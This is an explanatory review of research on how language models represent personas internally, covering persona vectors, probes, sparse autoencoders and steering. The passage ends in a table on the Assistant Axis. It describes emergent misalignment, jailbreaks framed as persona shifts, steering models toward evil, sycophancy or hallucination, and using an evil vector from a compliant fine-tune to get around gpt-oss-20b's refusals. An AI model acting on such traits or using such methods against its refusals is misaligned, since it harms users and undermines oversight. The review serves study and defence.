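# How language models represent personas internally, and how far findings about single features generalise

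## What a persona is inside a language model and how researchers look for it

A persona is a character, role or worldview that a language model adopts when it generates text. A chat model such as Claude or ChatGPT normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, but a user can tell it to answer as Charles Darwin in 1882. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that a model in this role affirms natural selection and denies any knowledge of DNA. Once the user drops the request, the model explains DNA as usual. Its weights, or stored parameters, are the same in both cases and only the input text has changed, so the difference between Darwin and the default assistant must lie in the numbers the model computes as it processes that text.

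Researchers have found many patterns that go with particular personas in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually find each pattern using one model, a limited set of prompts and a handful of characters. They need separate experiments to test whether it also holds for other prompts, characters and models.

### Characters learned from text

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Novels, interviews and forum threads are full of people who talk in their own way, so a network that predicts these texts well has to predict what different kinds of people would say next. Post-training then adjusts the resulting network, called a base model, with example conversations and feedback until it answers users helpfully.

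In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described a chatbot's behaviour as role play. They considered a base model with a short script placed before the user's words. The script introduces a conversation with an AI assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is whatever a character of that description would say next. They added that the model does not settle on one complete character in advance. In their example, a person playing 20 questions with a chatbot gives up and asks for the secret object. If the person then has the chatbot regenerate its answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it never picked one. Similarly, they argued, a conversation leaves a distribution of possible characters in play, a "superposition of simulacra",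 and each new exchange narrows it. They took no position on whether anything inside the network represents these characters, a question that later work on activations addresses.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave the idea its current name and a sharper form, while crediting it to earlier writers. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants too. A base model that continues the story sensibly needs some representation of what each of them wants and believes. On their account, pre-training teaches the model a great many such personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which becomes the default. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If x is a user's input and y is the response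 that the model learns to give, the update has the shape of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Training a model on a response gives more weight to the personas that would probably have given that response, and less to the others. This still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation can shift further. Marks and colleagues explain some jailbreaks as shifts of this kind, in which a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies.

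*The persona selection model* also offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code express wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. If people who slip vulnerabilities into code are more often malicious than other people, then training on such code should make the model give more weight to the Assistant being malicious. In the paper's comments on LessWrong, one reader objected that the explanation would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so the training might have produced an Assistant that was merely sloppy. One of the authors replied that the vulnerabilities in the training data look egregious rather than careless. The author also pointed to models that were trained to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century.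 The critic admitted that it was harder to argue for the opposite result in that case. The objection still has some force, because Bayes' rule fixes the direction of the shift but its size depends on how often each kind of person writes such code. Without that figure, the explanation is compatible with a large effect or a very small one. The critic suggested making surprising predictions before the experiment.

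Some of the evidence for persona selection comes from activations. Marks and colleagues note that tools for decomposing a base model's activations typically still work on its post-trained version, which suggests that post-training keeps most of the base model's concepts. They caution that representations first learned in post-training may be harder to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly notice the old ones and overestimate how much carries over. They also don't claim that the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future systems less persona-like. If the persona selection account is correct, experiments on activations should find that the Assistant shares representations with other characters and that many of these representations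 already exist in the base model.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and works on that vector in a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a communication channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in:

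x after the layer = x before the layer + f(x before the layer)

Here x is the residual stream and f is what the layer computes. The final x determines the probabilities of the next token. x can have hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP layers process each token separately and contain the neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of an MLP layer's own activations, fixed by the model's architecture. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Networks can apparently represent more properties than they have coordinates by letting the properties overlap, which researchers call superposition. An individual coordinate therefore tends to help represent many properties, rather than a single one such as pirates or Darwin.

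For this reason, most persona research looks for directions. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and activations further along it seem to go with more of some property. The assumption that models generally represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its most famous illustration is the word-vector arithmetic king − man + woman ≈ queen. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, trace this example to a 2013 study of an earlier kind of language model. They treat linearity as a useful simplification that holds in many cases but not all.

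### Reading a persona off the activations

The simplest way to find a persona direction is to compare averages. Researchers have a model answer questions under two conditions, record the activations at one layer over the tokens of the responses, average them and subtract:

v = (mean activation under condition A) − (mean activation under condition B)

The result is a contrast vector. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), for instance, contrasts the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) "Respond like a strategic planner." with "Do not plan or outline." The Assistant Axis, from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), is also a contrast vector, between the default Assistant and the average of many roles.

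Suppose a toy model has only three coordinates. Its mean activation is (3, 1, 0) when it answers as a pirate and (1, 1, 2) when it answers as the Assistant, so the contrast vector is (2, 0, −2). The middle coordinate is zero because both personas have the same value there; it might encode, say, that both write in English. Dividing the contrast vector by its length, √8 or about 2.83, gives a unit direction u = (0.71, 0, −0.71).

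To score any activation a along this direction, we compute its projection a · u by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The pirate mean projects to 2.12 and the Assistant mean to −0.71. If a new response has the mean activation (2.5, 1, 0.5), its projection is about 1.41, three quarters of the way from the Assistant to the pirate. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) makes the same measurement at full scale by averaging the layer 20 activations over each response that a model gave in an economic game, then taking the dot product with the vector for a trait.

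A related quantity, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The new response has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the pirate mean, but also 0.67 with the Assistant mean, because all these activations have a lot in common. Real activations do too, so Lu and colleagues subtracted the average over all roles before comparing the roles.

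A contrast vector picks up every average difference between the two sets of responses, including unintended ones. For example, pirate responses use nautical words and odd grammar, but if they are also shorter, the "pirate direction" will include length.

A linear probe approaches the problem as one of classification. Researchers collect activations with labels, such as pirate and not pirate, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

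p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

comes out close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. In the toy model, w = (1, 0, −1) and b = −1 would do. This probe gives the pirate mean a probability of 0.88, the Assistant mean 0.12 and the new response 0.73. High accuracy can have dull causes. A probe may have memorised which words go with which label, so researchers run a control in which they give words random labels and see how well the probe does on those, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. The label may also go together with something else. Sturgeon and colleagues, who use probes that separate true statements from false ones, acknowledge that these might track how coherent or how likely a statement is.

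Both of these methods need someone to name the persona beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version with three steps, where E and D are learned matrices and c is a learned offset:

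1. Encode and keep few: z = TopK(E(x − c)). The encoder scores every entry of the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
2. Decode: x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one direction, and the sum weights each direction by its score.
3. Compare: loss = ‖x − x̂‖². Training adjusts E, D and c to make the reconstruction error small.

A feature, also called a latent, is one of these directions together with its score. In the toy model, if a dictionary has many directions, including (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the pirate mean can be written as 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), with every other feature at zero.

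Real dictionaries are very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, but even that one loses a lot of information. When they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The missing information could include part of a persona.

Another difficulty is that features do not come with labels. Because there can be millions of them, researchers usually have another language model write a description of each feature from texts on which it is active. Gao and colleagues warn that this can produce an "illusion" of interpretability. They cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader description "stop" still earned a high score. A label such as "pirate" or "toxic persona" is likewise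 a hypothesis about what the feature represents. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

### Changing the activations

None of these measurements shows that the model uses what they find. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running and look at what happens to the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

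a′ = a + αv

In the toy model, setting α = 0.25 moves the new response from (2.5, 1, 0.5) to (3, 1, 0), the pirate mean. Setting α = −0.75 instead moves it to (1, 1, 2), the Assistant mean. *Persona Vectors in Games* used positive, zero and negative coefficients and recorded, among other things, how much money the model shared.

Ablation takes a direction away:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

This turns the new response into (1.5, 1, 1.5), whose projection on u is zero. The Assistant mean has a projection of −0.71, so setting the projection to zero does not return the response to the Assistant's value. The choice of baseline therefore affects what an ablation seems to prove. To ablate an SAE feature, the researcher sets its score to zero, which removes that feature's share of the sum.

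Steering and ablation support different conclusions. If steering along a direction makes a model talk like a pirate, that change is enough to produce the behaviour at that layer and strength, though the model may normally produce it in another way. If ablating the direction stops the pirate talk, either the model depended on that direction in that setting or the ablation damaged something more general. Researchers need controls to test for such damage, such as removing random features and checking that the output is still coherent.

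Two studies show that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truth in language models. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into SAE features and removed different sets of them. Removing features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing those chosen only for their alignment with the probe.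 So a feature can lie close to a good probe direction without the model relying on it.

Ronge and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a definition they take from the philosophy of science. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A persona feature should meet both conditions. Even then, the evidence covers only the cases that researchers have tested. When Ronge and colleagues steered the open model Llama 3.1, the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

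### Five tests of a single-feature finding

A single-feature finding is a claim that one feature, neuron or direction encodes or causes a behaviour. Such a claim can be true in the original experiment but false in other settings. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field has no settled principles for deciding when a result about one model is evidence about another, or even what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism. Five changes of setting matter most for personas.

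1. Reworded prompts. The model and the persona stay the same while the instruction changes, say from "You are a pirate" to "Answer as a buccaneer would". A direction that depends on one phrase fails here.
2. Other personas. A direction that separates pirates from the Assistant might really track old-fashioned English, or role play of any sort. A medieval monk and a modern trawler captain would help to tell these apart.
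3. Another dictionary for the same model. Researchers train a second SAE on the same model, with a different size or random starting point, and look for a matching feature. Features do not always reappear, and Gao and colleagues note that they become more specific as dictionaries grow, so a broad feature may have several narrow counterparts.
4. Changed weights. Post-training or fine-tuning alters the model, and the old direction may or may not still work. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model. Sturgeon and colleagues found a less complete match for truth: after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, the probe direction had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the one from the unaltered model.
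5. Another model. The finding has to recur in a network with different initial weights, and usually a different architecture and training set. Ronge and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that all models converge on the same basic features, from a weaker one, that models with similar tasks, data and architecture end up with similar features.

Behaviour alone, without any look at activations, gives reason to expect trouble with the first and last of these. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's preference between two answers shifts when one attribute of a persona changes, such as its tolerance for risk. For each attribute, they estimated a multiplier that describes how training had strengthened or weakened this effect. Even when rescaled to fit, multipliers from one model predicted another model's answers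 worse than a single common multiplier did in 40 of 42 transfers, significantly so in 29. After a change in wording, newly fitted multipliers predicted answers better than reused ones in all six pairs of models tested, although changing only the examples in a prompt often did little harm.

Their study also contains two warnings that apply equally to directions. First, the multipliers before and after rewording had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that came from a shared average. Once the researchers removed it, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Second, some apparent transfer came from recalibrating on the new setting. Similarly, a persona researcher who fits a new probe to a fine-tuned model and finds that it works has shown that the information is still readable there, but not that the old direction can still be used to read it.

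### Comparing directions from different models

For the fifth test, researchers cannot compare the pirate directions from two models by computing their cosine. The cosine is undefined if the two residual streams have different numbers of coordinates. Even if the numbers match, the comparison fails because the coordinates have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

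Suppose a second model computes the same things as the toy model but stores them with the first and third coordinates swapped. Its pirate mean is (0, 1, 3), its Assistant mean is (2, 1, 1) and its contrast vector is (−2, 0, 2). The cosine with the first model's contrast vector, (2, 0, −2), is −1. By that measure the two models represent pirates in opposite ways, although they would write identical text. A fine-tuned copy of a model, however, starts with the original's coordinates, so a cosine such as the 0.58 above is meaningful.

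Every relation inside a model survives the swap. In both toy models, the pirate and Assistant means have a cosine of 0.52 with each other, and the new response still projects to 1.41 on the model's own pirate direction. Researchers therefore compare patterns of relations between models. Lu and colleagues measured how closely every role lines up with the main axis of variation between roles in each of three models, then correlated these measurements between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. This match shows that the models arrange the roles in a similar order. To find out whether the axis also affects behaviour in the same way in each model, researchers have to steer every model along its own version of the axis and compare the results.

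## Trait directions extracted from contrasting prompts

In 2025 Runjin Chen and four colleagues automated the search for contrast vectors. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a short description, and the method returns a direction in a model's residual stream, which they called a persona vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains that this works in principle for any trait that someone can define. The name is a little misleading, because a character has many traits and each vector represents only one, such as evil or sycophancy (insincere flattery). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* notes that researchers use "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably.

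### From a description to a vector

For the trait "evil", the method goes as follows.

1. A strong language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, which tell the model under study to be evil or to be good. It also writes questions that allow either kind of answer, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. The model under study answers each question under both instructions, which it receives as system prompts.
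3. Another language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it is. The researchers discard answers that don't match their instruction.
4. For each remaining answer x, the researchers average the residual stream at one layer over the answer's tokens. Call the result h(x).
5. They subtract the mean of h(x) over the good answers from its mean over the evil ones, which gives the contrast vector.

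The filter in step 3 matters because chat models often refuse to be evil, and without it the "evil" average could come largely from refusals. Even with the filter, the vector may also slightly reflect that the model was told to be evil.

### Monitoring, steering and training data

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, while the sycophancy vector produced flattery and the hallucination vector produced invented facts.

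To test monitoring, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the persona vector was higher for prompts that led to evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers, even before the answer began. A developer could therefore get a warning before the model writes anything. But these system prompts closely resemble the ones used to produce the vectors, so the test is weaker evidence that the method can detect gradual drift over a long conversation, which Anthropic also hopes to detect.

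The researchers then fine-tuned models on data that instilled the traits. One dataset contained wrong answers to maths problems, and training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. After fine-tuning, changes in a trait correlated strongly with shifts along its vector, according to *Persona vectors*, a forum summary of the same work. Subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations reversed the change but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. Steering then supplies the trait that the data would otherwise instil, so training needs to change the weights less in that direction. Models trained this way kept their good behaviour, and their scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, fell little or not at all.

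The vectors also helped to predict what a dataset would do before any training took place. The prediction uses a quantity called the projection difference:

projection difference = average of (h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)) · u

where u is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Subtracting the model's own answer to the same prompt removes whatever the prompt itself contributes, so a question about a villain doesn't count against the dataset. The researchers applied this to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest typically showed less. This remained true after another language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the flagged samples looked harmless.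 Requests for romantic role play, for instance, scored high on the sycophancy vector.

The researchers don't know why averages over past answers predict the effects of training. Their guess in *Persona vectors* is that a persona is a hidden state that lasts for many tokens, so its recent expression predicts what comes next.

Behaviour after fine-tuning follows a pattern of its own. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. They converted each rate with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and fitted a straight line:

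Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

For each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted all five models well (R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Lines fitted without one of the models predicted that model better for sycophantic answers (median R² of 0.94) than for unsafe ones (0.67). How a trait spreads through a model's behaviour is therefore partly predictable from other models, but these results don't show whether the models' internal directions correspond.

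### When the directions form

The persona selection model implies that trait directions exist before post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tests this on 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B saved during pre-training. Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model continue sentences, such as one about Alex finding a wallet. They did this for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

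Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the method cannot extract them until the model can write coherent text displaying the trait. The steering effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

Post-training weakened some of these vectors, although they still steered the final chat model. OLMo-3 first went through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which weakened only the impolite vector. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect on its chat model.

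The directions changed considerably. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. This is a real resemblance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of coordinates have a cosine very close to 0, but the early vectors are still mostly at right angles to the late ones. Steering with the early direction still evokes the trait, but this doesn't show that the model has kept one fixed direction for it.

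Rewording the prompts had a similar effect. For evil, the researchers extracted more vectors from dialogues and from short stories. The cosines between these vectors and the one from descriptions of Alex were all below 0.5. Each vector still made the model more evil on the other kinds of prompt, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was small and not statistically significant. The kind of evil in the answers also depended on the vector. In OLMo-3, the dialogue vector rarely produced sadism. Replacing the judge with another company's model mattered much less, and the new vector for each trait had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old one.

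### An audit of 53 traits

Three or four traits are a small sample, and researchers may have picked ones that seemed likely to work. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits came from four areas: how a clinician talks to patients, general personality and style, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent. They classified each trait by its average score without steering (B) and the average change in that score at the strongest steering, over all the layers tested (Δ).

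- Natural: B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10. The model already shows the trait.
- Steerable: B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10.
- Intractable: B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the model gives no usable examples of the trait.

| Area | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
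| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Evil stands apart because gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any evil examples, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues count it as intractable.

Both models had all nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, by default. They also agreed on the six natural clinician traits, which include empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six natural ones. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or unwelcome styles, and hyperbole ranked first in both models. The models differed most on general traits, where gpt-oss-20b had more defaults and more resistance. Two models are too few to tell whether this difference comes from size, model family or post-training.

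The conclusion that steering barely affects default traits partly reflects a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, however good its vector is. Testing whether the model depends on that direction would require steering against it, which the audit did not do systematically. The audit also lacked random vectors of the same length as a control, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. The labels are therefore a rough guide to behaviour and provide little evidence about how a model represents a trait.

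Zeng and colleagues were able to obtain an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b by extracting it from a public fine-tuned version that complies with harmful requests. Adding this vector to the original model raised the average evil score to as high as 61.6. In this case, a direction transferred from a fine-tuned model back to its parent despite the difference in weights. The model still refused at times, when its written reasoning stated that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course.

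### New tasks and combined traits

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026) used the same two models as Chen and colleagues but studied 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, emojis or rhyme. They chose the best layer and strength for each vector using short questions like those used to produce it, and required the text to stay coherent.

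Even under these favourable conditions, some vectors did little or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone were among the ten most effective preferences in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works better for styles that affect the whole text in the same way. The method adds the same vector at every token, but a rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line. Some preferences worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

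The researchers then had the steered models summarise documents and write emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising text under headers transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became stronger. However, a different judge scored the new texts on a different scale, and the steering strengths still came from the short questions. Some of the losses may therefore reflect the judge or an unsuitable strength, and the vector may still point in a useful direction. Either way, a developer who wants to extract a vector once and use it everywhere faces the same practical problem. Subbiah and colleagues add that monitoring could fail for the same reason when the inputs are unlike those used to extract the vector.

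Combining vectors caused further losses. With two at once, trait scores fell by 16 to 40 points on average, depending on the model and the combination method. With four, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their general traits in Qwen3-8B and found that both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67 and both weakened in 40. All 40 of those pairs consisted of two steerable traits. Pairs with a natural trait were less prone to this, perhaps because the model would have shown that trait without steering.

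### How an average hides failures

Suppose steering raises a trait's score by 4 on six questions, leaves it unchanged on one and lowers it by 2 on three. The average effect is +1.8, which looks like a success even though steering failed to raise the score on four of the ten questions.

Failures of this sort are common. Tan and colleagues drew attention to them in 2024, and Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. He used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, each set testing one behaviour. In one set, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and the behaviour is a preference for the quick reward. For each question he computed

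m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Steering works on a question if it raises m and backfires if it lowers m. Raising m may not change the answer, because if m goes from −4 to −1, the model still scores the other option higher.

Steering raised m on average, but it lowered m on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the prompts used to extract the vector. For individual behaviours, the share of questions on which steering lowered m ranged from 3% to 50%.

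Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. The first was how closely the difference vectors agreed in direction. Each pair of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. If three differences are (4, 0), (4, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (2, 0.67). Its cosine with the first two is 0.95 or higher, but with the third it is −0.71, so for that example the steering vector points largely the wrong way. Disagreement also shortens the average, because opposing parts cancel. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

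The other property was how well the steering direction separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. When Braun projected the activations onto this direction, the two groups were distinct for steerable behaviours but overlapped for unreliable ones. Both measures correlated with larger average effects and fewer backfires. They describe a whole behaviour, though, so a user can't predict from them which particular question will go wrong.

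Braun compared seven ways of eliciting each behaviour, with and without instructions and worked examples. Cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, a wider range than for the evil vectors in OLMo-3. Yet the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever prompts he used. He concluded that the difficulty of steering a behaviour depends mostly on how the model represents it, and that a single direction may approximate that representation badly. His evidence is correlational and comes from single-token answers by one older model.

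Longer answers also vary a great deal. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the standard evil vector raised the evil score by 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5. If one answer in seven gained 78 points and the rest gained nothing, the mean would be 11.1 and the standard deviation 27.3, which is almost the same. The average could therefore reflect large increases in a few answers rather than a small increase in every answer.

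Billa (2026) proposes a different predictor in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. It applies the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores, to an earlier layer's activations and counts how often the correct token scores highest. Across 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is in, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Scores from one model also predicted steering in others almost as well. However, these concepts all had one-token answers and closely matched prompts. In a more varied set, the correlation across concepts was weak and not significant. Character traits have no single correct token, so the measure would need adapting before it could predict how well steering works on them.

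Billa also found that factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B could be steered only at late layers. Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect. Traits can often be steered in the middle. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, got the most unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by steering there. But the best layer varies even among chat models. In the 53-trait audit, it was most often layer 20 for Qwen3-8B and layer 15 for gpt-oss-20b.

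### Probes in persona coordinates

A vector that is unreliable for steering might still be useful for detection. But probes can also transfer poorly, because they can rely on one dataset's topics and phrasing. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to prevent this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* by restricting the information available to the probe.

They worked mainly with Llama 3.2-3B. For deception, they had the model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, along with the default Assistant. They averaged the layer 14 activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, a kind of role vector, then subtracted the mean of all these vectors from each one. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which the vectors varied most. The first direction separated the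 deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the Assistant close to the honest group. Five sycophantic and five blunt characters gave a similar result for sycophancy.

To train a probe, Mahadik and Skapars projected each activation onto the top three directions, which reduces thousands of coordinates to three numbers. They used five datasets for each behaviour, training a probe on one and testing it on the others. For most pairs of different datasets, these probes did better than probes trained on the full activations. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The projection may have removed quirks of the dataset that are useful clues when the training and test examples share them.

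The five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters. The deception datasets showed no such clear split. Mahadik and Skapars also combined the characters for both behaviours into one set of directions. This helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done badly.

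They leave open whether the two clusters reflect distinct states in the model or the way they built the directions. Results from the larger Llama 3-8B broadly agreed, but both models are small and belong to the same family. The datasets are small too. One of the sycophancy sets had just 84 training examples and 22 test examples, so a few answers could noticeably change a probe's score.

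## A map of 275 roles and the axis that marks the default Assistant

Mahadik and Skapars chose their 15 characters for being honest or deceptive, so honesty was likely to be the main difference between them. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a map of 275 roles that they had not chosen for any one trait. The roles include gamers, editors, consultants, ghosts, oracles and a hive. They mapped these roles in three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for the default Assistant on each map.

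### From roles to vectors

Lu and colleagues drew up the list of roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work, leave room for character to show. For the default Assistant, the researchers collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, some with one of four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and the rest with no system prompt.

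A model told to be a ghost may answer as a ghost (fully role-playing), answer as an AI with a ghostly manner (somewhat role-playing), or not take on the role. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the responses into these three groups, and the researchers discarded the third. For each role, they averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over the response tokens, separately for the two remaining groups, to get role vectors. They required at least ten responses for each vector. A model can therefore have both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The totals ranged from 377 vectors in Llama to 463 in Qwen.

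To find the main differences between roles, the researchers subtracted the average role vector from each one and applied principal component analysis. If each role is a point in space, the points form a cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is most spread out. In symbols, if r is a role's vector after the subtraction, the first component is the direction p of length 1 that maximises

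sum over all roles of (r · p)²

The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Suppose four roles lie at (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The first component points along the first coordinate, whose squared values add up to 64 out of a total of 68. It explains 94% of the variance, so a single number per role describes these positions quite well.

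Four components explained 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for vectors with thousands of coordinates, and Lu and colleagues call the low-dimensional space persona space. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the mix of fully and partly played roles differed between models.

The components of persona space explain much less of the variance in activations during ordinary chat. On 18,777 Assistant responses to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, they explained between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think that the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Any set of directions taken from real text will explain some variance, so it is hard to say whether 19.4% is a lot without knowing how much the same number of directions from, say, a map of topics would explain.

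### Agreement that weakens after the first component

The first component runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it is nearly the same in all three models. The later components are less similar across the models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
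| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

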